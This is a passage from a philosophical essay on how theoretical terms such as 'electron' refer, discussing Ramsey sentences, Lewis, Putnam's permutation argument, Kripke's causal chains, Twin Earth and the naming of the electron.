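2. Every *electron* has *negative charge*, which causes it to swerve towards a metal plate wired to the battery terminal marked "+".
3. *Electrons* cause a spot of light wherever they strike a coated screen.

All the other words are old, including "gives off", "strike" and "causes".

To form the Ramsey sentence, we first join the three sentences with "and", treating "electron" as the name of a kind of thing and "negative charge" as the name of a property. We can abbreviate the result as T(electron, negative charge). Next we replace the two names with variables, which gives the formula T(x, y):

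A heated wire in a vacuum tube gives off things of kind x; everything of kind x has property y, which makes it swerve towards a metal plate wired to the battery terminal marked "+"; and things of kind x make a spot of light wherever they strike a coated screen.

This formula is not yet true or false, because x and y stand for nothing in particular, but we can ask whether a given pair fits it. Water drops and wetness don't fit it, since heated wires don't give off water. Finally, we put "There are a kind x and a property y such that" in front to get the Ramsey sentence, or in symbols ∃x ∃y T(x, y), where ∃ means "there is".

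The Ramsey sentence contains neither new term, yet it has the same consequences as the original theory for anything we can express in old terms. From either one we can infer, for example, that moving the plate to the other side of the tube will move the spot of light. But the Ramsey sentence cannot tell us what "electron" means, since the word no longer occurs in it. Carnap therefore added a second sentence: if any pair fits the formula, then electrons and negative charge are such a pair. Lewis required that exactly one pair fit, which let him define each new term outright:

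- "Electron" names the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) fits T and no other pair does.
- "Negative charge" names the y such that, for some x, the pair (x, y) fits T and no other pair does.

In symbols, the definition of "electron" is

electron = ℩x ∃y ∀u ∀v [T(u, v) ↔ (u = x and v = y)]

where ℩x means "the x such that", ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "if and only if". The part in square brackets ensures both that x and y fit the formula and that nothing else does. Neither new term appears in either definition, so the circle has gone.

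If no pair fits, the new terms name nothing. Lewis's example is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things release. If several pairs fit, Carnap's sentence implies that the terms name one of them but doesn't specify which. Lewis argued in 1970 that the terms name nothing in that case, because scientists who propose a theory hope that only one set of things fits it. By 1984 he allowed that a term with two equally good candidates refers indeterminately to both.

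The toy theory itself fits more than one kind of particle. Muons are particles with the same charge as electrons but about 200 times the mass. The mixed kind "electron or muon" fits all three sentences, since heated wires give off some of its members, and all its members swerve towards the plate and light up the screen. We could exclude muons by adding a fourth sentence that gives the electron's mass. Lewis noted that strengthening a theory in this way makes it less likely that several things fit it, but more likely that nothing does.

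A term introduced this way can refer to a thing whose nature nobody yet knows. Lewis imagined physiologists who suppose that certain cells secrete a hormone, a substance of unknown composition that regulates certain chemical reactions. Biochemists later find that one substance, with a known formula, does exactly this and that nothing else does. Their discovery and the definition of the term together imply that the hormone is that substance, without any further assumption. On this view, the physiologists had been referring to that substance all along.

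### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be for its pull to explain the discrepancy. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from the Berlin Observatory and found the planet less than a degree from Le Verrier's predicted position. Astronomers named it Neptune only after seeing it, but Le Verrier had been thinking about it for months as the planet beyond Uranus that was disturbing its orbit.

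In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury, whose elliptical orbit slowly turns a little faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. He proposed that something unseen was circling closer to the Sun. An amateur astronomer then told him about seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. Observers searched for it for decades. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without another planet.

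Le Verrier used the same method in both cases. He thought of one planet as whatever planet disturbs Uranus and of the other as whatever planet disturbs Mercury, and he may have been equally confident about each. For a descriptivist, the only difference that matters is that the first description fits something and the second does not. There need not have been any difference in Le Verrier's head between the symbol that referred and the one that didn't.

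Descriptivism also explains what people searching for Vulcan had in mind. Lewis treated the sense of a new term as a rule that determines what the term would name in any possible situation. "Vulcan" names nothing in the actual world, but it would name a planet in a world where a single planet inside Mercury's orbit disturbed Mercury. He compared such terms to "Santa Claus", which has a sense but no bearer. This explains how a symbol that refers to nothing can still have content, which was a serious difficulty for theories based on images.

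But Neptune did not fit Le Verrier's description very well. He placed it about a fifth too far from the Sun on average and estimated its mass at roughly twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued in 1847 that Neptune was therefore not the planet the calculations had predicted, and that finding it there was a happy accident. If Le Verrier's figures were part of the description, Peirce was right and Le Verrier's thoughts about the planet had referred to nothing. Lewis suggested that a term may refer to whatever best fits the theory, provided it fits well enough. Neptune surely does, but we need a way to decide which mistakes matter.

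### Which claims define a term

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argued that usually nothing determines exactly which claims define a scientific term, and that this usually does no harm. He divided the claims that scientists accept about a thing into three groups. The "yes" claims definitely help to define the term, the "no" claims definitely do not, and nothing settles whether the "perhaps" claims do.

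For "atom", Papineau suggested that the "yes" claims might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, that each element has its own species of atom, and that atoms of different species combine in simple whole-number ratios. The claim that atoms have nuclei might be a "perhaps". If only one kind of thing fits the "yes" claims, and it also fits the "perhaps" claims, then "atom" refers to the same things whether or not its definition includes nuclei.

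This gives a reasonable result for Le Verrier's two planets. The claims that Neptune is a planet beyond Uranus and that it disturbs Uranus's orbit would be "yes" claims, while the claim about the exact size of Neptune's orbit would be a "no". The list of "yes" claims can't be too short. If the list for "Vulcan" contained only the claim that Vulcan makes Mercury's orbit turn faster than expected, the name would refer to the curvature of space and time near the Sun, which has that effect. Astronomers don't say that Einstein discovered what Vulcan really is, presumably because being a planet was part of what they meant by the name.

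Papineau argued that a theory can define its own terms without being true by definition, so experiments can still count against it. The definition establishes only that if exactly one kind of thing fits the "yes" claims about atoms, then atoms are that kind of thing. Chemists have to discover whether anything does fit them. People can also stop believing a theory without changing the meaning of its terms, as we do when we deny that phlogiston exists.

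Lewis proposed in 1972 that a term refers to whatever fits most of the claims people accept about it. Papineau objected that this gives every claim the same weight, and that nobody knows how to count claims. He preferred to rank the claims by importance and let the referent be whatever scores reasonably high. "Reasonably high" is vague, but this is harmless if the referent is the same wherever we set the threshold.

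The vagueness does matter when something fits the "yes" claims but not all the "perhaps" claims. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that electricity was a fluid too. When both ideas proved false, they concluded that caloric didn't exist but continued to believe in electricity. Papineau saw no semantic reason for the difference, and suspected that it depended on whether the scientists who revised each theory wanted to appear to be continuing a tradition or breaking with it. He thought that in such cases nothing had settled whether the old word referred until people refined its definition. This is a significant concession for a descriptivist, though Papineau thought such cases were exceptional.

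### Newman's objection

The toy theory describes electrons in words we already understand, such as "causes" and "gives off". Russell tried to describe the unperceived world with much less. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he held that we can know only its structure, and nothing of its intrinsic qualities. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Max Newman compared this to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. He then argued that structure by itself gives us almost no information.

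Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, if we draw a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group.

Suppose all we know about three unperceived events is that some relation puts them in order, so that one comes before both the others and another comes before only the last. Any three things have such a relation. For a teapot, the Eiffel Tower and the Pacific Ocean, we can list the pairs (teapot, tower), (teapot, ocean) and (tower, ocean). In the standard logic that Russell helped to develop, such a list of pairs is a relation, and this one puts the three things in order. So we have learned only that there are three events. The same reasoning works for any structure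 and any collection with the right number of members. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that we then need observation only to discover how many things there are in the world, and the rest follows by logic.

Newman showed that even if a mere list is not a real relation, it is easy to find a real relation that holds between the same things. If we name one of four events with a Roman letter and the others with Greek letters, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links the first event to each of the other three. This relation is trivial, so the defender of structure will want to count only important ones. Newman replied that we would then have to compare the importance of relations when all we know about them is which things they hold between. Importance would have to be a basic and unanalysable feature of the world, which he thought absurd.

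Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, and suggested causal proximity, which holds between adjacent or overlapping events. He saw two problems with this. Anyone who admits one piece of knowledge that goes beyond structure has to explain why we could not have more, and it is not obvious how people who know the relation only from their own perceptions can apply it inside an atom. Russell replied in a letter of 24 April 1928, which he later printed in his *Autobiography*. The letter is usually read as conceding the point, but Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the text.

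The objection would defeat the toy theory if we replaced its old terms with variables as well. We would be left with the claim that some things have some properties and stand in some relations, which is true in any large enough world. Lewis avoided this by keeping the meanings of the old terms fixed, even when they apply to things nobody can observe. John Winnie published a proof in 1967 that if any set of things fits a scientific theory, several do. Lewis pointed out that Winnie let the meaning of a phrase like "is bigger than" vary for unobservable things, as long as it stayed the same for observable ones. If the phrase means the same for molecules as for visible objects, the proof doesn't show that more than one set of things fits. Statisticians face a problem similar to Newman's when they infer hidden quantities from data, and they also need extra assumptions to solve it.

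### Putnam's permutation argument

Lewis's method gives new terms referents only if the old terms already have referents. Lewis saw that it was tempting to apply this method to the whole language at once, a view he called global descriptivism. On this view, our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true. Putnam argued in *Realism and Reason*, in *Models and Reality* (1980), and in *Reason, Truth and History* that this leaves what our words refer to almost completely undetermined.

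A small example shows why. Suppose a language has only three names, "Mercury", "Venus" and "Neptune", and one relational phrase, "is closer to the Sun than". On the usual interpretation each name refers to the planet we expect, and the phrase applies to these pairs:

(Mercury, Venus), (Mercury, Neptune), (Venus, Neptune)

Now let every name refer to a different planet. "Mercury" refers to Venus, "Venus" refers to Neptune, and "Neptune" refers to Mercury. If we changed only the names, some sentences would change from true to false. So we make the same replacements in the list of pairs, and the phrase now applies to:

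(Venus, Neptune), (Venus, Mercury), (Neptune, Mercury)

To test a sentence, we find the planets its two names refer to and check whether that pair, in that order, is on the list.

| Sentence | Pair on the usual interpretation | Pair on the new interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus | (Mercury, Venus) | (Venus, Neptune) | True |
| Mercury is closer to the Sun than Neptune | (Mercury, Neptune) | (Venus, Mercury) | True |
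| Venus is closer to the Sun than Neptune | (Venus, Neptune) | (Neptune, Mercury) | True |
| Venus is closer to the Sun than Mercury | (Venus, Mercury) | (Neptune, Venus) | False |
| Neptune is closer to the Sun than Mercury | (Neptune, Mercury) | (Mercury, Venus) | False |
| Neptune is closer to the Sun than Venus | (Neptune, Venus) | (Mercury, Neptune) | False |

The three remaining simple sentences, such as "Venus is closer to the Sun than Venus", are false on both interpretations, because neither list pairs a planet with itself. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. General sentences keep theirs too. For example, Mercury makes "Something is closer to the Sun than everything else" true on the usual interpretation, and Venus makes it true on the new one.

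The new interpretation of the phrase even corresponds to a real relation. Venus comes after Neptune in the alphabet, and Neptune after Mercury, so the phrase now applies to two planets exactly when the English name of the first comes later in the alphabet. Newman had used trivial relations of this kind.

We can do the same with a language of any size by shuffling all the objects and adjusting every predicate to match. Putnam's best-known example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual situation, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Under the new meanings, the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation. Knowing which sentences are true, and in which situations they would be true, is therefore not enough to work out what the words refer to.

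Putnam also drew a bolder conclusion, in his model-theoretic argument. Any consistent theory has a model, a collection of objects, perhaps only numbers, on which all its sentences are true. If the world contains enough things, we can match them one for one with the objects in the model and reinterpret every word accordingly. The theory is then true of the world, whatever else the world is like. Putnam took this to undermine metaphysical realism, the view that even an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, might be false. He used the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, which concerns the sizes of models, but Lewis pointed out that the argument hardly needs it, because it depends only on the matching.

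Lewis called the conclusion incredible. He accepted that the reasoning refutes global descriptivism and inferred that something besides the truth of our theories must help determine what our words refer to.

### Natural properties

Lewis thought the missing constraint comes from the things we refer to. The members of some classes, such as electrons or pieces of silver, are objectively alike, while most classes are arbitrary collections. Lewis held that words refer to natural things and properties unless there is good reason to interpret them otherwise. He treated naturalness as a matter of degree. Metal things form a less natural class than silver things, green things a less natural one still, and grue things the least natural of the four. Grue things are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that the less natural a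 property is, the longer its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge.

The best interpretation of a language balances giving words natural referents against making what people say come out true. If only naturalness counted, "cat" might refer to some property in fundamental physics, which is much more natural than being a cat. In the example of the planets, naturalness doesn't help us choose referents for the names, because Mercury is as natural as Neptune, but it does help with the relations. Being closer to the Sun is a fairly simple matter of distance, whereas defining alphabetical order in physical terms would require describing human writing. Naturalness also counts against "electron or muon" as a referent, and Papineau likewise noted that we must restrict the candidate referents of theoretical terms to natural properties and kinds.

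But naturalness can't decide between equally natural candidates. Suppose a theory consists only of the law that particles with the same charge repel each other and particles with opposite charges attract. If we swap the referents of "positive" and "negative", the law remains true, and neither charge is more natural than the other. To tell them apart, we need to connect one of them to something we already understand. The toy theory does this by linking negative charge to the particles that heated wires give off.

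The main difficulty is metaphysical. Lewis had to hold that things divide into natural and arbitrary classes whatever anyone thinks or says. This is close to the unanalysable "importance" that Newman rejected. Putnam called the idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover such divisions, so anyone who takes physics at face value already believes in them.

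Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, called this commitment anti-nominalism and looked for a way to do without it. He observed that people who use the word "cat" can't coherently wonder whether it refers to cats, because they use the word to ask the question. That may reassure speakers about their own language, but it is less help in explaining, from the outside, why a state in another person's brain or in a machine refers to cats.

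### Keeping "causes" among the old terms

Another reply appeals to causation. Papineau remarks that philosophers have paid too little attention to which terms must count as already understood. These must include words for physical connections, such as "causes", as well as words for observable qualities, such as "red" and "square", or unintended interpretations will always be possible. In the toy theory, if "causes" keeps its ordinary meaning, whatever "electron" refers to must really cause spots of light on screens. Numbers don't cause such spots, so this rules out a model made of numbers.

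Putnam answered that "causes" is also a word, so if we don't know what makes "cat" refer to cats, we don't know what makes "causes" refer to causation. Adding "'Cat' refers to whatever causes our uses of it in the right way" to our total theory only adds another sentence, and the shuffled interpretation can make that sentence true by reinterpreting "causes" along with everything else. The causal theory of reference would be just more theory in need of interpretation, although Putnam had once seen causality as "anchoring language in reality", in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

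Lewis, following Michael Devitt, objected that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. If causation constrains reference, then "cat" must actually have the right causal connection to cats, whether or not anyone has a theory of that connection. It isn't enough for the sentence about causation to be true on some interpretation. Lewis admitted that his side cannot win the debate by the usual rules, because Putnam can ask what gives the words of any answer their reference. But he thought an answer could be correct, and could have determinate reference because of the constraint it describes, even if it would never satisfy a determined sceptic.

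Lewis seems right about this, but not every descriptivist can use his reply. Suppose my symbol for beech trees refers to them because I think of them as the causal source of my uses of "beech tree". Then the causal connection is only part of my description, and Putnam can fairly ask what gives "causal source" its reference. Lewis preferred this view, which he called causal descriptivism, to a purely causal theory, so he needed natural properties to rule out reshuffled assignments of reference. If causation itself fixes reference, thinkers need not be able to describe it, and they may not need to describe the referent either. But a proponent of this view still has to explain which of the many causes of a student's word "electron" the word refers to.

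## Reference passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, persuaded many philosophers that descriptivism is wrong about ordinary names. People often know too little about someone to describe him uniquely, and much of what they believe about him may be false, yet they seem able to refer to him by name. Kripke proposed that they can do this because the name reached them through a chain of speakers that goes back to the person himself.

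### Gödel and Schmidt

All that many people know about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable set of axioms can prove every truth about whole numbers). If descriptivism is right, they use "Gödel" to refer to whoever proved this. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had actually written the proof, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. Descriptivism implies that, in this case, people who say Gödel proved the theorem are saying something true about Schmidt, but Kripke thought they are plainly saying something false about Gödel.

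Kripke also gave real examples. Many people believe that Giuseppe Peano discovered the Peano axioms for arithmetic, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote. People who have missed the footnote have a false belief about Peano, not a true belief about Dedekind. Similarly, someone who thinks that Columbus was the first person to realise the Earth is round is thinking about Columbus, not about some ancient Greek who realised it earlier.

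Other speakers have no description that fits only one person. A passer-by may know only that Feynman was a physicist, and Kripke suspected that most people think of Cicero simply as a famous Roman orator, without supposing that he was the only one. Even a description that fits only one person may be circular. Some people say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity and, if asked what that theory is, answer that it is Einstein's theory.

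Not everyone agrees with Kripke about Gödel. Machery and three colleagues reported in 2004 that they gave similar stories to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong. The American students gave Kripke's answer a little over half the time, and the Hong Kong students about a third. Stanley noted in *What Kripke Should have Said* (2008) that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments against descriptions. The survey weakens the story as evidence, but it has less bearing on the case of people who have just overheard Feynman's name and ask who he is.

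A descriptivist might choose a more cautious description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke replied that a speaker may be out of date. If most people now credit Dedekind with Peano's axioms, a speaker who still credits Peano is wrong about Peano, even though the cautious description would pick out Dedekind. This kind of description also can't work for everyone at once. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so if each of them uses "Gödel" to mean the man to whom the others attribute it, nothing determines who that man is.

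P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker can borrow a reference from another, so that "Gödel" might mean "the man Joe calls Gödel". Kripke agreed that speakers borrow references but denied that such descriptions fix them. Suppose a woman learned the name "Cicero" from Smith, who used it for the orator, but mistakenly thinks she got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. If her own description fixed the reference, she would be talking about the spy. Kripke thought she is talking about the orator, because the reference depends on where she actually got the name.

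### How a name travels

Kripke's alternative has three steps:

1. Someone gives a thing a name, in what he called an initial baptism. They may point to the thing, or they may pick it out by a description.
2. Other people hear the name, use it and pass it on.
3. Each person who learns the name intends to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for.

Napoleon's parents named him Napoleone in Corsica. Soldiers, ministers and enemies met him and used his name in letters and memoirs, historians read these, and a present-day reader learns the name from the historians. The name still refers to him, although its form changed along the way. Kripke remarked that the prophet Isaiah would not have recognised the English version of his name. The reader may even believe that Napoleon was the king whom the revolutionaries guillotined. That description fits Louis XVI, but the reader has a false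 belief about Napoleon, because the reader's use of the name traces back to him.

This account also explains why the reader is thinking about Napoleon and not about the books, although the books are nearer links in the causal chain. The reader learned the name from the books, but people had given it to a man. If Napoleon had had an identical twin, the chain would still lead back to only one of them.

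The intention in step 3 is essential. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, a causal chain links your use of the name to the emperor, but you are not referring to him. "Santa Claus" may similarly go back to a historical saint, though children who use the name today are probably not talking about him. Kripke was less sure about a teacher who takes his neighbour's name, George Smith, and tells his class a made-up story that George Smith squared the circle. It isn't clear that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

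Because of such cases, Kripke said he was offering a better picture rather than a theory with exact conditions. He also pointed out that his picture relies on speakers intending to keep a name's reference, so it does not explain reference in terms of anything more basic. It explains how a speaker who has never met Napoleon can refer to him if other speakers already could, but not how the earliest speakers could. This gap may seem small for Napoleon, since they could see him.

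The chain of speakers behind "Vulcan" is as good as the one behind "Napoleon" except at its beginning. Astronomers took the name from one another and intended to keep its reference, but the planet Le Verrier described did not exist. Keith Donnellan said in 1974 that the history of such a name ends in a block. This explains why "Vulcan" refers to nothing, but the description in the baptism still seems to be needed to explain what the astronomers were looking for.

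### Twin Earth and the division of linguistic labour

Putnam extended the argument from names to words for kinds of thing. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, so an English speaker and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs and sensations. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community had applied the word to the liquid around them and to anything else of the same kind.

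Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that "water" kept its meaning when scientists discovered that water was H₂O. If the word had meant any clear, drinkable liquid until then, the scientists would have been giving it a new meaning rather than making a discovery. If they are right, people who had only a sample of water could refer to a substance with a certain hidden structure long before anyone could describe that structure.

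Tobia, Newman and Knobe found in a series of experiments that ordinary speakers tend to think the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense and not in another. Putnam's conclusion may therefore hold for only one of two uses of "water", the one chemists need, in which the hidden structure matters.

Some speakers don't even have samples. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his ideas of the two trees were much the same, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some members of a community can identify elms, and the rest rely on them, just as most people who buy gold rings leave the testing of gold to jewellers. This reliance is called deference, which means using a word to refer to whatever others, such as experts, use it to refer to. Putnam did require speakers to have some minimal knowledge, so a person who thinks an elm is a kind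 of soup has not learned the word.

Deference helps explain how the chemistry student's word "electron" refers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kripke's account of how names are passed down fits science poorly, because scientists learn their terms from recent textbooks and articles, not from the papers that introduced them. But a textbook can also be a link in the chain, and students don't need to know about the earlier links. The encyclopedia's related objection is harder to answer. Physicists know what they are talking about and can identify electrons in experiments, and a chain of speakers does not explain that.

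Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that a person's community affects what they think as well as what their words refer to. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but who comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and the same private history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There the man would be right, but he would not be thinking about arthritis, because nobody in that community has a word for arthritis in particular.

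Critics of Burge have said that the man is wrong only about the word, and that his thought was about the wider group of ailments all along. The man's response to the doctor counts against this. Instead of saying he only misused a word, he concludes that he was wrong about his disease and asks what else could be the matter with his thigh. If Burge is right, examining every belief and image in a person's head would not be enough to work out what that person's internal symbols refer to.

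### Madagascar

Gareth Evans described a case in which the chain of speakers seems intact but the name's reference changes. In *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), he cited the story that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard about the place from sailors, misunderstood them, and applied the name to the island off the coast. He meant to use the name as they did, and each later speaker also meant to keep its reference. On Kripke's rough statement, "Madagascar" should therefore still refer to part of the mainland, but it clearly refers to the island.

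Evans concluded that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. Almost everything people believe about Madagascar comes from the dealings that sailors, mapmakers and residents have had with the island over centuries. On this account, causation still determines reference, but it runs from the thing to a body of information rather than from a baptism to a word. Kripke's conclusion about Gödel also follows from this account, because the false story about the proof derives from Gödel's own conduct, not Schmidt's.

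Kripke accepted the example in notes he added to the lectures. He said that a present intention to refer to a particular thing can override the older intention to keep a name's reference. That seems right for Madagascar, since people who live there can point to the island and say that they mean it. Michael Devitt suggested more generally that a name has many groundings. Each time someone uses the name for a thing in front of them, they tie it to that thing again, so one mistake at the start loses its importance.

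People have fewer chances to correct a mistake about what a name refers to when they can't perceive the thing named. No historian can point to Napoleon and say "I mean him". If two early chroniclers had confused the deeds of two minor kings, readers might now have a name whose chain leads back to one king but whose associated information comes mostly from the other. Evans's view favours the king who is the source of most of the information. If each is the source of about half, there may be no fact about which king the name refers to.

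### Naming the electron

People can name a thing they cannot point to by describing its effects. Kripke's example was Neptune, which Le Verrier could have named before anyone saw it, as the planet disturbing Uranus. Kripke stressed that such a description fixes the name's reference without giving its meaning. Le Verrier could consistently have thought that if something had knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, Neptune would not have caused the disturbances.

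In 1874 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney argued that electricity comes in natural units. When a current breaks up a dissolved compound, the same quantity of electricity passes through the liquid for each bond broken. In 1891 he named this quantity the "electron". He had not found any particle that carried it, and he wrote that electrons could not be removed from atoms.

J. J. Thomson removed electrons from atoms in 1897, though he did not use Stoney's word for them. He was studying cathode rays, which cross a nearly empty glass tube when a high voltage is applied between two metal electrodes inside it. Charged plates and magnets bent the rays, as they would bend a stream of negatively charged particles, and the amount of bending let Thomson calculate the ratio of the particles' mass to their charge. The ratio was roughly a thousandth of that for a charged hydrogen atom, and it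 stayed much the same when he changed the gas in the tube or the metal of the electrodes. Thomson concluded that all matter contains these particles, which he called corpuscles. George FitzGerald soon suggested that they were free electrons, and other physicists adopted this name, although Thomson avoided it for years.

Thomson could thus use the word "corpuscles" for whatever particles made up the rays in his tube. He later held many false beliefs about them, such as that a hydrogen atom contains about a thousand, when it contains only one. These beliefs were still about electrons, because the rays, not his theory of the atom, fixed what the word referred to. Niels Bohr and later physicists disagreed with him about how electrons behave in atoms, but they could refer to the same particles.

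When the word "electron" was introduced in 1891, it referred to Stoney's quantity of charge, not Thomson's particle. Like "Madagascar", it changed its referent when people began using it for something else that they had better reason to talk about. The word refers to electrons today because experimenters have since worked with them in millions of tubes, chambers and circuits, not because of how it was first used. Students borrow the reference from those experimenters.

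### The qua problem and phlogiston

A description such as "whatever causes this" is too loose for a baptism, as it was for Hume's relative ideas. It fits the battery that powered Thomson's tube as well as the particles inside it. Even the particles alone leave the reference ambiguous, because they were electrons but also negatively charged particles and bits of matter, which are wider kinds with other members. Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". The namer picks out a thing as a member of some kind, and causation alone does not determine which kind.

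The problem arises even for things people can see. Someone who introduces a word by pointing to a tiger might be naming tigers, cats, mammals or striped things. But people who can see tigers can find out which by trying the word on other animals, such as a lion. When a thing is unobservable, they must rely on their beliefs about it to decide whether another effect has the same kind of cause.

The obvious solution is for the namer to think of the referent under some general description, such as "the charged particles in the ray". Devitt and Sterelny accepted that naming requires something like this. But a baptism can then fail because the namer has a false belief. Many German physicists at the time thought cathode rays were waves. If they had been right, "corpuscle" as Thomson introduced it would have referred to nothing.

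Phlogiston illustrates why a theory of reference should allow for terms that fail to refer. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed in it thought that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. Antoine Lavoisier later showed that burning things take up oxygen from the air instead. Yet the flames and the change in the air were real, so the name could have been tied to something. Papineau objects that a causal theory risks making "phlogiston" refer to air that has lost its oxygen, and "spirit possession" to a psychological disturbance, although neither term refers to anything. One could equally argue that the chemists had been talking about oxygen all along, since oxygen is responsible for burning. A causal theorist can avoid these results by requiring the referent to be something that burning bodies release, but this again makes reference depend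 on a description.

Papineau adds that physicists introduced "positron", "neutrino" and "quark" for hypothetical particles before any experiment had revealed them, so there was nothing to baptise. The first two examples are weaker than the third. Carl Anderson photographed a positron's track in 1932, before the particle had that name. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay, and a causal theorist could count the missing energy as the neutrino's effect. Murray Gell-Mann introduced quarks in 1964 to explain a pattern among known particles, several years before experiments found signs of small hard constituents inside the proton. Protons are in some sense an effect of quarks, but so is almost everything else, and physicists could single out quarks among the causes of a proton's behaviour only by using Gell-Mann's theory.

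### Mixed theories

Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a scientific term need not refer in the same way each time a scientist uses it. He studied the phrase "dephlogisticated air", which Joseph Priestley used for the gas he obtained by heating a red compound of mercury. When Priestley explained the phrase, he meant air without phlogiston, and since phlogiston does not exist, the phrase referred to nothing. But Priestley also breathed the gas and reported that his chest felt light and easy afterwards. Kitcher thought that Priestley was then referring to the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen, and that his report may well have been true.

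Kitcher called the set of ways in which a community fixes a term's reference its reference potential. The reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" included descriptions from the phlogiston theory and encounters with samples of oxygen. Chemists who accepted the theory assumed that all of these picked out the same thing. They were mistaken, so we can't translate the phrase with a single modern word. Kitcher's account explains how Priestley could make real discoveries using the vocabulary of a false theory and how Lavoisier could learn from him.

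It is harder to say what fixes the reference on a given occasion. Kitcher appealed to the speaker's dominant intention, but Priestley had no reason to rank his intention to refer to the gas in his vessel against his intention to refer to air without phlogiston, because he believed they were the same thing. We know they were not. Crediting him with whichever intention makes his sentence true may be a good way to read old chemistry, but it doesn't establish that either intention was dominant in his own mind.

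Stathis Psillos proposed in 1999 that a theoretical term refers to whatever satisfies its core causal description, which covers only what the thing is supposed to do and which of its properties let it do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view, an older and a newer term refer to the same thing on two conditions. Their supposed referents must play the same causal role in producing a range of phenomena, and the newer term's core description must include the properties from the older one that make the thing the kind of thing it is (its "kind-constitutive" properties).

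For "electron", the core description might be that a particle with a certain charge and mass produces cathode rays and takes part in electric currents. Thomson's beliefs about the number of electrons in an atom would not be part of it. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing because burning bodies release no substance that makes them burn. Psillos's view keeps the advantage of naming by effects, since scientists can be wrong about much else and still refer, and the core description specifies which cause they mean. This is close to Lewis's definitions of theoretical terms with most of the theory removed. It also makes no use of chains of speakers, since the causation it relies on runs from electrons to the glow in the tube.

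The encyclopedia objects that Psillos does not explain what makes a property kind-constitutive or how we could recognise one. He only infers that such properties must exist from the fact that nature divides into kinds. This is a serious gap, because whether a term refers depends on which properties are constitutive. Psillos argued that nineteenth-century physicists who wrote about the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, were referring to the electromagnetic field, which does carry light's energy. That is plausible if carrying light was what made something the ether. But many of those physicists thought of the ether as a mechanical substance that filled space. If being such a substance was constitutive, they were referring to nothing, like the astronomers who looked for Vulcan. Papineau had the same difficulty in deciding which claims define a term, and he accepted that sometimes nothing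 settles which ones do.

A mixed theory can still explain most of what a student does with the word "electron". The student defers to a teacher, who defers to physicists, and the physicists refer to electrons through electrons' effects and some true beliefs about what produces them. The causal-historical chain explains how the student refers to electrons, even if the student's beliefs about them are few and mostly wrong. The physicists must have some further connection to electrons, and a description seems to be part of it.

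### What children believe about germs

Children start to use words for invisible things very early, mostly because adults talk about them. In *Germs and Angels* (2006), Paul Harris, Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues investigated how firmly children believe in such things. They asked young children about familiar animals, about scientific things such as germs and oxygen, about beings adults vouch for, such as God and Santa Claus, and about monsters and impossible creatures such as flying pigs. For each one, a child said whether it exists and then, according to Live Science's *How Children Learn About God and Science*, whether they were very sure or not so sure.

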